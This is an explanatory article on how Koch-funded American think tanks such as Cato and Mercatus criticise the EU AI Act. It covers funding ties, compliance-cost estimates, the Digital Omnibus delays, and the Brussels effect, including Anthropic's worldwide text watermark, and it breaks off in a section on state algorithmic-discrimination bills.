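# Koch-funded think tanks on the EU AI Act as a warning to the United States

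## The AI Act and the groups that criticise it

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union regulation that sets common rules for AI in all member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. Since 2022, when the law was still a draft, several American free-market think tanks have cited it as an example the United States should avoid. The best known are the Cato Institute and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Both began with backing from Charles Koch, the billionaire behind the industrial conglomerate Koch, Inc. The think tanks argue that the Act reduces innovation in Europe and that its rules affect Americans even though no American legislature voted for them.

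### What the Act requires

In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators elsewhere had produced. The rules mostly depend on what an AI system is for, so a single employer's systems could fall into all four of the Act's risk tiers.

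The AI Act bans software that reads employees' emotions at work, along with eight other practices, including social scoring. It classes a program that sorts job applicants' CVs as high-risk. The high-risk tier covers AI for uses the Act lists as sensitive, which also include exam scoring, credit decisions, policing and border control. It also covers AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. For a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, the Act requires only transparency, meaning that people must know they are dealing with a machine. It sets no new rules for the spam filter on the recruiter's inbox, and the European Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU in this last tier.

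Most of the compliance work concerns high-risk systems. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, the firm that develops and sells it, must assess and reduce the risks and check the quality of the data behind it to limit discriminatory results. The provider must also build in activity logs, human oversight and protection against cyberattack, and write documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs, the organisation using it must keep a human in charge, and both must report serious incidents.

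The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms use to build products. Providers must summarise their training data, respect EU copyright law and give technical information to the firms that build on their models. They have stricter duties to assess and mitigate risk for models with "systemic risk", a class that starts at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) in training. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, cites an estimate that twelve developers have probably reached that threshold, seven of them American and one European.

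The Act can apply to companies with no office in Europe. Article 2, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and users outside the EU when people inside the EU use the system's output. An Ohio firm that uses AI to rank job candidates for a client in Munich is therefore covered.

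The fines partly explain why the American debate is so heated. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Article 99 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, puts the maximum for most other breaches at €15 million or 3%. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the same lower limits for the fines the Commission can impose on providers of general-purpose models.

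Because the percentage applies to all of a company's revenue, the maximum fine can be very large relative to its AI business. Nagrath uses the example of Microsoft, which had $281.7 billion of revenue in its 2025 fiscal year and a projected $13 billion a year from AI. Seven per cent of its total revenue is nearly $20 billion, more than its projected AI revenue. Three per cent, the rate that would apply to a breach of the rules on general-purpose models, is about $8.5 billion. These are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when it fines a model provider. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

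The Act applies in stages, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, rearranged them. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and from the amendment as published in the Official Journal, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to foster AI literacy among staff |
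| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins, including the Commission's powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material; generative systems already on the market must make their output identifiable |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring |
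| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also keeps an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start. These systems must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. As of December 2026, no company has had to meet the high-risk duties, which are the heaviest in the Act short of a ban.

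### Who the critics are

"Koch network" is a loose label for the foundations, think tanks and advocacy groups that Charles Koch and his associates founded or fund. It does not imply that one office directs them all. The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group hostile to Koch's politics, used the tax and election filings of 34 organisations that it regards as Koch-controlled to put their combined net spending in 2023 at $833 million.

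Stand Together is the umbrella body for this philanthropy. Its grant-making arm, Stand Together Trust, was formerly the Charles Koch Institute. The trust's tax return, *Form 990* (2025), records $132.5 million in grants in 2024 and $142.4 million in 2023. ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust* lists Brian Hooks, who also runs Stand Together, and Koch's son Chase among the directors on the trust's recent returns.

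Groups vary widely in how much they depend on Koch money. At the high end, Americans for Prosperity, the network's campaigning arm, received more than $170 million of its $185 million budget in 2023 from two other Koch-controlled bodies, according to the Center for Media and Democracy. None of the five think tanks most relevant here is documented as depending on Koch money that heavily.

Mercatus, which Charles Koch founded with Richard Fink, comes nearest. The Center for Media and Democracy counts more than $305 million in Koch foundation grants since 2005 to George Mason University, Mercatus and a sister body, the Institute for Humane Studies, combined. Most of that may have gone to the university, so the total is not a measure of Mercatus's income. The governance tie is clearer, as Siviq, which compiles tax filings, lists Hooks as a Mercatus director in 2022. Mercatus also has other donors,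 including the Sarah Scaife Foundation, a conservative funder outside the network, from which Granted AI, another compiler, records $350,000 in 2023.

Charles Koch agreed to pay for the Cato Institute's launch, and it opened in San Francisco in 1977, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. In 2012 he and his brother David, who together held half of the institute's shares, sued over another quarter, which had belonged to its late chairman, William Niskanen. The ABA Journal's *Who Owns the Cato Institute* noted that a win could give them control. Bob Levy, then Cato's chairman, publicly accused the brothers of wanting "complete control of the Institute", while David Koch blamed Cato's president, Ed Crane, for forcing the fight. Under the settlement, which EBSCO's *The Cato Institute* summarises, Crane retired, Charles Koch left the board, David Koch could stay on it, and the board gained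 the power to choose its own successors.

This is the strongest evidence of independence for any of the five, because Cato resisted its founder and suffered somewhat for it. Koch funding continued, however. InfluenceWatch, a reference site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, describes both Cato and Mercatus as regular recipients of Charles Koch Foundation grants. The Center for Media and Democracy lists Cato among Stand Together Trust's 2023 grantees but gives no amount.

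Less is documented about the other three. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, received $100,000 in 2024 from the Stand Together Chamber of Commerce, a membership body in the Koch network, according to Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*. The grant was for general operating support, with no stated link to AI. *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, from the climate news site DeSmog, reports that the Foundation for American Innovation counts Stand Together Trust among its supporters, but gives no figure. Dean Ball, one of the foundation's senior fellows, worked at Mercatus and then as a White House AI adviser before joining it.

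The Abundance Institute, a newer technology-policy group, is tied to Stand Together through staff. Neil Chilson, who leads the institute's work on AI, was earlier a research fellow at Stand Together. Such career moves show that people in this field know and hire one another, but they are not evidence of a grant.

Koch, Inc. also has a business interest in AI. In October 2025 it said its real estate arm was moving into building data centres in cities such as Chicago, Kansas City and Atlanta. DeSmog sees a second motive in data centres' heavy demand for electricity, from which Koch's oil and gas business could profit. Americans for Prosperity has lobbied for looser rules on supplying that electricity. Neither Koch, Inc. nor Americans for Prosperity answered DeSmog's request for comment.

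The company's interest in data centres is real but only indirectly linked to the AI Act. The Act regulates people who supply and use AI systems, and a builder of American data centres gains from lighter European rules only if they make the whole industry grow faster. The data-centre business explains a wish for cheap power and quick permits much better than it explains a think tank's paper on European law. Cato and Mercatus were also arguing against regulation long before the company had data centres to sell.

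### What funding can and cannot show

Money affects which arguments get made often and well. A donor who gives away more than $130 million a year can pay scholars to study a subject full-time, and readers have good reason to ask whether those scholars ignore inconvenient studies. But only checking the scholars' claims can show whether they are true.

A grant also doesn't show which way the influence ran. A donor may change a think tank's views or choose one that already shares its own, and the tax return looks the same either way. Stand Together also associates with a wider range of groups than the Koch label suggests. Its grant-making arm, Stand Together Trust, lists the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that works on technology policy "with a focus on equity and democratic values", at one of its events. The listing mentions no grant, so it is evidence only of contact.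 The donor list of the Niskanen Center (2024), a think tank named after the same late chairman of Cato, includes $150,000 from Stand Together in August 2023 and, five months later, $1 million over two years from the Hewlett Foundation, which is not usually counted as part of the Koch network. Someone inferring the centre's opinions from its donors would reach different conclusions depending on which grant they looked at.

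Disclosed grants can also understate the ties. The Center for Media and Democracy counts $102.1 million in gifts from Koch organisations to the National Philanthropic Trust since 2019. The trust is a donor-advised fund, which pools gifts and passes them on under its own name, so outsiders cannot match its grants to the original donors. A group with no disclosed Koch grant may therefore still have received Koch money, but the lack of a grant is not evidence that it did.

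Groups outside the Koch network make much the same case, which is perhaps the best reason not to judge the argument by its funding. Nagrath, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, argues that the Act burdens American firms, discourages investment and helps China catch up. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has pressed similar objections. It is unrelated to the Stand Together body with a similar name. The Chamber has its own interest in the matter, since its members would pay the compliance costs, but the argument would need an answer even without Koch funding.

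### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The dispute over the AI Act reflects an older disagreement about who should carry the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, governments may restrict a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. Supporters of permissionless innovation think new technology should be lawful by default and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. The best-known statement of their view is *Permissionless Innovation*, a 2014 book by Adam Thierer, who worked at Mercatus before moving to R Street.

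The CV-sorting program could learn to favour men if it were trained on ten years of a company's hiring in which managers mostly chose men. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the vendor of a new program of this kind to check for that bias before selling it. This means examining the data, documenting the tests, keeping logs and making sure that a person can overrule the ranking. The vendor pays for this work whether or not the program turns out to be biased, and a small firm with a good product may decide not to sell in Europe.

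Under permissionless innovation, the vendor can sell the program immediately, but American civil rights law still forbids employers to discriminate by sex, whether or not they use software. An applicant or a regulator can sue. Supporters also argue that real use reveals faults that no one would have predicted from paperwork, and that the fair comparison is with human recruiters, who have biases of their own.

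The case for checking AI systems in advance depends heavily on whether anyone would otherwise notice the harm. The European Commission justifies the Act partly on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant was unfairly treated. A woman whom the program ranks 400th receives the same letter as the other rejected applicants and has no obvious reason to call a lawyer. If that is the usual situation, a remedy that depends on complaints will miss most of the damage. The case for making every vendor prove its product safe in advance is much weaker if regulators and rival firms can test such tools from outside and catch the bad ones quickly.

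Neither side applies its principle without exception. The Act does not regulate most AI, which amounts to permissionless innovation, and the think tanks accept laws against fraud and discrimination. The two sides disagree about products whose harm is plausible but unproven, when everyone who wants to sell them must pay for the checks.

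## The argument that the Act costs Europe innovation

The critics' economic case starts with who pays for the checks the Act requires, and when. Thierer, then at Mercatus, made this case in *Why is the US following the EU's lead on artificial intelligence regulation?*, published in The Hill in July 2022. He predicted that the draft Act would harm AI in the same way he thinks European data rules harmed internet companies, by scaring away investors and talent and hitting small firms hardest.

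The argument depends on fixed costs. A vendor of high-risk AI has to set up compliance procedures before it sells anything, and these cost much the same however many customers it wins. Thierer cited an official estimate of $193,000 to $330,000 to set up a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products, plus $71,400 a year to maintain it. The original study gives the same figures in euros, but the two currencies were worth almost the same that month. Even the lower setup estimate is 19% of annual revenue for a startup with €1 million in sales, compared with 0.2% for a company with €100 million. Some founders will therefore stay out of the market or launch elsewhere, established companies will face fewer rivals, and European customers will get new products late or never.

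David Inserra made a similar case for Cato in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024), presenting the EU as a "cautionary tale" whose regulation has "largely crushed European tech innovation". He added that large companies have a reason to welcome such rules, since they can manage the cost and new competitors may not be able to. His main concern is speech, because if few firms can afford to launch a chatbot, users who dislike the content policies of the existing ones will have no alternative.

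Fixed costs burden small firms more than large ones under almost any regulation. There is little doubt that the Act's do too, and the disagreement is over how much more.

### Europe's shortage of technology giants

Inserra's evidence is that the EU has only three of the world's 50 largest technology companies and one of the 49 private startups worth more than $10 billion. He takes the first count from the ranking site CompaniesMarketCap and gives no source for the second. His paper was published on 16 July 2024, 16 days before the AI Act entered into force, so neither figure can reflect the Act's effects. But Inserra blames a broader "long-standing overregulatory approach" and lists the Act beside two recent laws on online platforms and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018.

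The figures are weak evidence even for that broader claim. Europe does have few technology giants, but a count of companies does not show how much of the gap is due to regulation rather than to other differences between Europe and the United States. Thierer traces the problem to data restrictions that began in the mid-1990s and names Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and Amazon as the kind of company Europe lacks, but Microsoft, Apple and Amazon all started before the EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995. Later rules may have made it harder for European rivals to catch up, but they do not explain why those three companies started in the United States.

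The gap in AI is also older than the AI Act. Thierer's own figures put private funding of AI startups in 2020, the year before the European Commission proposed the law, at $4 billion in Europe, $36 billion in the United States and $25 billion in China. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) puts the EU's share of world investment in AI startups at 6% around 2021, and Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, puts it at 6% for the first half of 2024. The two sources may count deals differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that investors left the EU while the Act went from proposal to law.

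Economists have several other explanations for Europe's position. MacCarthy and Propp (2025), in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, follow the legal scholar Anu Bradford in pointing to three of them:

- Europe's capital markets are underdeveloped, so a startup that needs €100 million to train a model finds fewer local investors able to supply it.
- Bankruptcy laws punish failure, which deters people from founding risky companies.
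- The EU's digital market remains fragmented, so a firm cannot expand across it as easily as an American firm expands across the states.

Energy prices and labour law also belong on the list. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, reported in 2024 that European companies paid two to three times the American price for electricity, which data centres use in huge amounts. Strict rules on dismissal make it expensive to hire a team for an experiment that may fail.

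Regulation could still be a further cause. Bruegel recommends deeper venture capital markets and also wants the EU to end the uncertainty about the AI Act as quickly as possible. But each additional cause makes it harder to infer the effect of one law from Europe's overall record.

### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR allows a better test because it took effect on a known date, so economists could compare markets before and after. Thierer quotes one such study's conclusion that the law had come "at substantial costs in foregone innovation". The study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that launches of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

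*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018. It found that the monthly number of EU deals fell by about a quarter relative to the American number. The comparison removes worldwide swings in funding, which would affect both sides, but not other changes in 2018 that affected only one side. A rise in American deals could therefore produce the same result as a fall in European ones.

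These studies are the critics' best evidence, because they show that a European digital law can reduce entry and investment, at least for a time. They are much weaker evidence of how large the AI Act's effect would be. The GDPR applied at once to nearly every firm that handled personal data, including makers of free apps with few users, who could withdraw them at little loss. The AI Act puts its heavy duties on a minority of systems, but for those systems the work needed before launch is probably more demanding than anything the GDPR requires of an ordinary app.

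### The €31 billion estimate

The best-known figure for the cost of the AI Act itself comes from the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF. In 2021, Benjamin Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* estimated that the annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025 and that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The €31 billion figure was still in use in March 2026, when the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE published an article titled *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

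Mueller worked from a study that CEPS, another Brussels think tank, had carried out with two partners for the European Commission. The researchers imagined a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and priced the work that each proposed requirement would add:

| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
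| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| **Total** | **€29,277** |

The total is 17% of the development cost. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) criticised Mueller for apparently applying that 17% to all European spending on AI. The requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15% of all AI systems. CEPS also pointed out that companies do some of the required work anyway, since a firm that sells software has to check that it is accurate. Excluding that work lowers the estimate for 2025 to €18,629 per system, or 11% of the development cost.

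The effect on the result is large. The table below gives the average cost per €100 of all AI investment, assuming for simplicity that high-risk systems cost as much to develop as others. The last column scales Mueller's €31 billion by the same shares.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | Cost at 17% | Cost at 11% | Five-year total, scaled from €31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | €17.00 | €11.00 | €31 billion |
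| One third | €5.67 | €3.67 | €10.3 billion |
| 15% | €2.55 | €1.65 | €4.7 billion |
| 10% | €1.70 | €1.10 | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | €0.85 | €0.55 | €1.6 billion |

CEPS's objection is correct, although CEPS was defending its own work for a client with a stake in the law. A tenth of Mueller's €10.9 billion for 2025, minus 36% for work that firms would do anyway, is about €0.7 billion. That is within the original study's estimate of €347 million to €726 million for the EU's cost that year. The predicted fall in investment has the same problem, because a rule that covers one project in ten can hardly cut total investment by a fifth.

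Mueller defended the estimate, telling Tech Monitor that the sectors on the Act's high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the European economy and that the Commission's figure of 10% was arbitrary. CEPS had already pointed out that the Act lists specific uses within a sector, not the whole sector. In education, for example, it covers software that grades or admits students but not most other software a school might use. Even if 35% were the right share, the five-year total would be about €11 billion, roughly a third of the published figure.

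Mueller had a better reply to the point that companies already do this work. He asked why, then, the EU needs a law. A Commission official answered that people's safety and fundamental rights could not depend on the goodwill of companies. That is reasonable, but it implies that the law will impose costs on the firms that were not doing the work, which are the ones it is meant to change.

### How much AI is high-risk

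Mueller said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate depends on what share of systems count as high-risk. He was right, and later evidence suggests the Commission's estimated range for that share was too low, at least for startups.

In autumn 2022, Hub France IA and its partner associations asked 113 AI startups in six EU countries to classify their main product. A third thought it was high-risk, and the share rose to about half when the associations included less certain cases. If a third of products are high-risk, the average cost in the table is more than twice the figure for the Commission's upper case. About half of the startups expected the Act to slow their AI development, and around 12% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI. However, the startups were judging a draft, and 35% had not looked into the Act before the survey. The associations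 that ran the survey were also campaigning for lighter rules.

A newer study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), relies less on founders' opinions. Researchers used a language model and legal reviewers to classify 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German startups. Of the 559 startups they could classify, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use. The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15% does not hold for German startups. But the Commission was estimating the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute measured the share of companies with at least one high-risk use. With about four uses per startup, a quarter of companies could have a high-risk use even if a much smaller share of all uses were high-risk.

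The same study found no difference in private funding between the risk tiers, and so no sign that investors were already avoiding the high-risk startups. The most direct evidence so far therefore doesn't support the critics' prediction, though the comparison is only descriptive and investors may react once the duties start.

### The burden on small firms

The claim about small firms is better supported than the €31 billion figure, and much of the support comes from the Commission's own study. In it, CEPS and its partners wrote that the cost of a quality management system could create an entry barrier and reduce competition. They estimated that compliance for one product would cost a 50-person company €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. The companies they consulted said they would also need outside lawyers, who charged €250 to €1,600 an hour and whose fees the estimate excludes.

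Mueller put the cost for a small business at €400,000, apparently by adding the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. The Commission called this a "truly exceptional case", because most companies affected would already have a quality management system. Mueller replied that this strengthened his point, since the firms without one are mostly newcomers. His is the stronger argument, because a cost that established firms have already paid is a textbook barrier to entry.

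To reduce its effect on small companies, the Act gives them simpler documentation, lower fees and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's supervision. The appliedAI Institute for Europe says it is unclear how much money these measures will save.

TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a February 2026 survey by ACT, a trade group for app developers, in which 58% of developers in the EU and the UK reported launch delays because of regulation. The question covered regulation in general and the sample included British firms, so the figure is at best a rough guide to the Act's effects.

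### Whether the delay proves the critics right

The high-risk duties have not started, so any harm they have done so far must come from firms anticipating them. This can happen because a firm designing a product in 2025 has to consider the rules of 2027. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur with an AI tutor who refused to enter the European market because he believed the product would soon be illegal there. The Act would allow the tutor as a high-risk system and ban only a feature that reads pupils' emotions. His mistake may still have kept a product out of European schools, which is as much an argument for clearer rules as for fewer rules.

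When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it justified the delay by citing the lack of technical standards, which translate a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" into tests an engineer can run. *Making digital regulation work*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, counted about 35 planned standards and estimated that a company would need six to twelve months to put one into practice. Most would be finished only months before the original deadline of August 2026. The Commission then missed its own February 2026 deadline for explaining which uses count as high-risk, and published draft guidelines in May.

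BABL AI's *European Parliament Study Warns Overlapping AI Laws Could Hinder Innovation* recounts that in July 2025, 45 large companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock". Two months later, Draghi said the high-risk phase should be "suspended until we better understand its drawbacks". He wanted regulators to judge AI models afterwards, by their real capabilities and demonstrated risks, which is close to what the American think tanks recommend. He also said the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European businesses by 20% relative to American ones. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act at the Commission, went further and said he now doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all.

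These critics are serious, and none of them is an American libertarian. MacCarthy and Propp conclude that the Omnibus responded more to European fears about innovation than to pressure from the Trump administration. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that a Cypriot minister praised the deal for cutting companies' recurring administrative costs. European politicians have thus accepted part of the critics' argument.

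EU politicians have not accepted the conclusion that the Act was a mistake. The Omnibus postponed the dates and simplified some procedures, but it kept the main high-risk duties and added a new ban. The politicians' worry also does not show how much harm the Act has done. The postponement bears out the complaint that the EU wrote detailed duties before anyone knew how to meet them. It also means that nobody can properly test the main prediction, that those duties will drive out small firms, before December 2027.

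MacCarthy and Propp doubt that the delay will help much. They think European firms are too far behind in cloud computing and large language models for lighter rules to close the gap, and that American success owes more to subsidies, tax credits and fast permits than to deregulation.

### OpenEvidence leaves Europe

The clearest example of a product withdrawn from Europe is OpenEvidence, an American AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions from medical journals and data. It left the EU and the UK in April 2026. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* reports the company's $12 billion valuation and its claim that 40% of American doctors use the tool daily.

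In its notice, which HLRnet's *OpenEvidence* reproduces, the company blames "mounting regulatory uncertainty" about the treatment of AI systems in both places and names the EU AI Act, "among other rules". This directly supports the critics, because a company with a popular product cited the Act as a reason for leaving.

The notice does not cite the Act as the only reason, and the British withdrawal suggests there were others. The UK is outside the EU and has no equivalent law, although Telecare Aware says British guidance has taken a similar approach. The EU's older rules on medical devices also place software used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, above the lowest risk category. A tool for doctors could have trouble with those rules even without the AI Act.

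OpenEvidence left about a week before EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties. Even under the old timetable, the duties for AI in medical devices were more than a year away. The company was therefore reacting to rules it expected, as the critics say firms do. The case fits their account of small firms less well. A company worth $12 billion that had just raised $250 million could afford a quality management system, and its departure left more room for smaller competitors willing to stay.

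## How EU rules reach Americans

When OpenEvidence left Europe, its American users kept the product they already had. The critics' second argument is that if a company stays in Europe, changes its product to satisfy the AI Act, and sells that version everywhere, Americans get it too.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded on the idea in a 2020 book. The rules can spread de facto, when companies follow them in countries whose laws don't require it, or de jure, when governments write similar rules into their own law. The GDPR spread both ways. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a count in which 58% of popular websites gave American users two of the GDPR's main rights, to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. California also passed a privacy law much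 like the GDPR.

### When one product is cheaper than two

Bradford's theory has five conditions:

- The EU market is big enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
- EU regulators have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would have nothing to change.
- Buyers cannot easily escape the rules. Few Europeans will emigrate to get a better chatbot, although a hedge fund can move its money.
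- A company finds it cheaper to run one product worldwide than to split its markets.

For AI products, much depends on the last of these. Siegmann and Anderljung express it as a comparison of the profits a company can make outside the EU. One version for everyone wins when:

(sales of the EU version − running cost of EU compliance) > (sales of a separate version − cost of meeting local rules − cost of maintaining two versions)

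A company that stays in Europe pays the one-off cost of setting up EU compliance whatever it offers Americans, so that cost doesn't affect its choice. The quality management system, though a heavy burden for a European startup, therefore has little effect on what Americans get.

If the vendor of the CV-sorting program had no local rules to meet in America, its choice would depend on cost. In an example with invented numbers, following EU rules there as well might cost $200,000 a year in extra monitoring and $100,000 in lost sales, because more human checks make the program slower. The vendor would sell Americans the European version if maintaining a second one cost $500,000 a year, but would make a separate American version if that cost $50,000.

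The cost of making a second version depends mainly on how early in development the two have to diverge. A rule about training data may force a developer to train two models, while a rule that chatbots must be identified as machines requires only a line of text, which the company can show to visitors with EU internet addresses. When European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla split its markets cheaply by using a software update to cut back Autopilot features only in Europe.

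### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They expected some parts to spread through companies and others to stay in Europe.

| Part of the draft | Would companies apply it worldwide? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products | Likely | Makers of medical devices tend to sell one product globally, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
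| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Compliance may require changes during training |
| Hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers see compliance as a mark of quality |
| Credit scoring, education, policing | Unlikely | Markets are regional, or the buyer is a government |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Weakly | A notice is cheap to show only to Europeans |
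| Bans | Mostly unlikely | Companies simply don't sell the banned product in Europe |

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the high-risk requirements might spread by the de jure route, with other countries using them as a model for their own laws, because the EU was early and was promoting them. Governments might also copy the Act to ease trade, or because companies that already complied lobbied for their competitors to face the same rules. They thought the US federal government was much less likely to copy the Act than China was, since China has often borrowed from EU law. But they thought American states might copy parts of it, most likely California.

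Most of these forecasts cannot be tested until the high-risk duties start.

### How the critics use the idea

Inserra makes the boldest claim about AI, writing that the Brussels effect is "likely limiting the diversity of AI options available to Americans" because developers design new products with foreign speech laws in mind. He gives the claim one sentence in his Cato paper and names no product that Americans lost or that a developer altered.

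The Cato Institute has since returned to the subject, but mostly to discuss other laws. On an event page, Cato asks what the Brussels effect means for Americans in speech, privacy and competition, and recommends writing by its own Jennifer Huddleston on Britain's Online Safety Bill and on legislation to protect children online. Because the Online Safety Bill is British, Cato is using "Brussels effect" to refer to foreign regulation in general.

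R Street Institute's *How the "Brussels effect" harms the U.S. tech sector* (2026) has better evidence. It describes internal TikTok documents, presented at a congressional hearing, that gave compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act as the "primary motivation" for changing the platform's global content rules. That is a de facto effect on what Americans can post. It is also evidence against Siegmann and Anderljung's guess that much of the Act would affect only Europe because companies could cheaply follow different rules in different markets.

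But the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. A platform that removes a post in Ohio to satisfy a European regulator restricts an American's speech, which a vendor does not do by testing its hiring software for bias. The TikTok case therefore shows that European digital rules can affect Americans, but leaves open whether the AI Act's rules do. The R Street article also concedes that no direct American policy can stop companies from setting global standards, and criticises the Trump administration for pressuring platforms itself.

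### Watermarks on Claude's text

A better test came in August 2026, when the AI Act began to require providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, quotes the provision, which covers text as well as sound, images and video. Although the duty is legally binding, the code of practice on how to meet it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

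Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude chatbot, signed the code in July. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the watermarking method. A language model can often choose among several next words that would work equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", both "grey" and "overcast" fit, and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the choices in a long passage fit the pattern.

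Anthropic says it adopted the watermark to comply with the AI Act. It applied the watermark worldwide at launch because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", and the marking was still worldwide in early December 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry it, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An American who asks Claude for a cover letter now gets marked text because of a European law. So does a user in Britain, where neither the Act nor the code applies directly, according to the law firm Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

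This is a de facto Brussels effect, and the company's explanation matches Bradford's fifth condition. CREATe mentions a possible second cause, a similar California law that took effect on the same day, but Anthropic cites only the EU law in its statement. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected transparency rules to spread weakly, but they were thinking of visible notices, and the draft they studied did not require marks in text.

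OpenAI made the opposite choice. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company will watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and that developers who build on its models can opt in. So at least one company of similar standing thinks it can treat the EU differently from other markets. Euronews' headline, *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026), is only half right, because the Act forced Anthropic to mark text for Europe and Anthropic extended the marks to everyone else. Anthropic says it is still looking at other approaches, so the worldwide marking may not last.

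The watermark also seems to affect Americans little. Anthropic says it has no practical effect on quality and does not raise the price. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) raises a more serious problem. The watermark can flag text that Claude has only proofread, although the Act exempts such text. Anthropic replies that a few corrections usually leave too little to detect, but it accepts that proofread text can carry a mark. A writer whose employer took the mark as proof of AI authorship would have a fair complaint, but the EU did not require proofread text to be marked.

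None of this supports Inserra's fear that choice will narrow. The watermark does not limit what Claude can say, and Americans who dislike it can use another chatbot. Inserra argues in the same paper that AI users can change provider in a few clicks.

### Whether the states copied the AI Act

Dean Ball made the de jure argument in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball, 2025), published in February 2025 while he was at Mercatus. He warned that American states were importing the Act through bills against "algorithmic discrimination". These bills covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and schooling. Businesses using such systems would have to write risk plans and impact assessments, and developers would have to supply the information for them.

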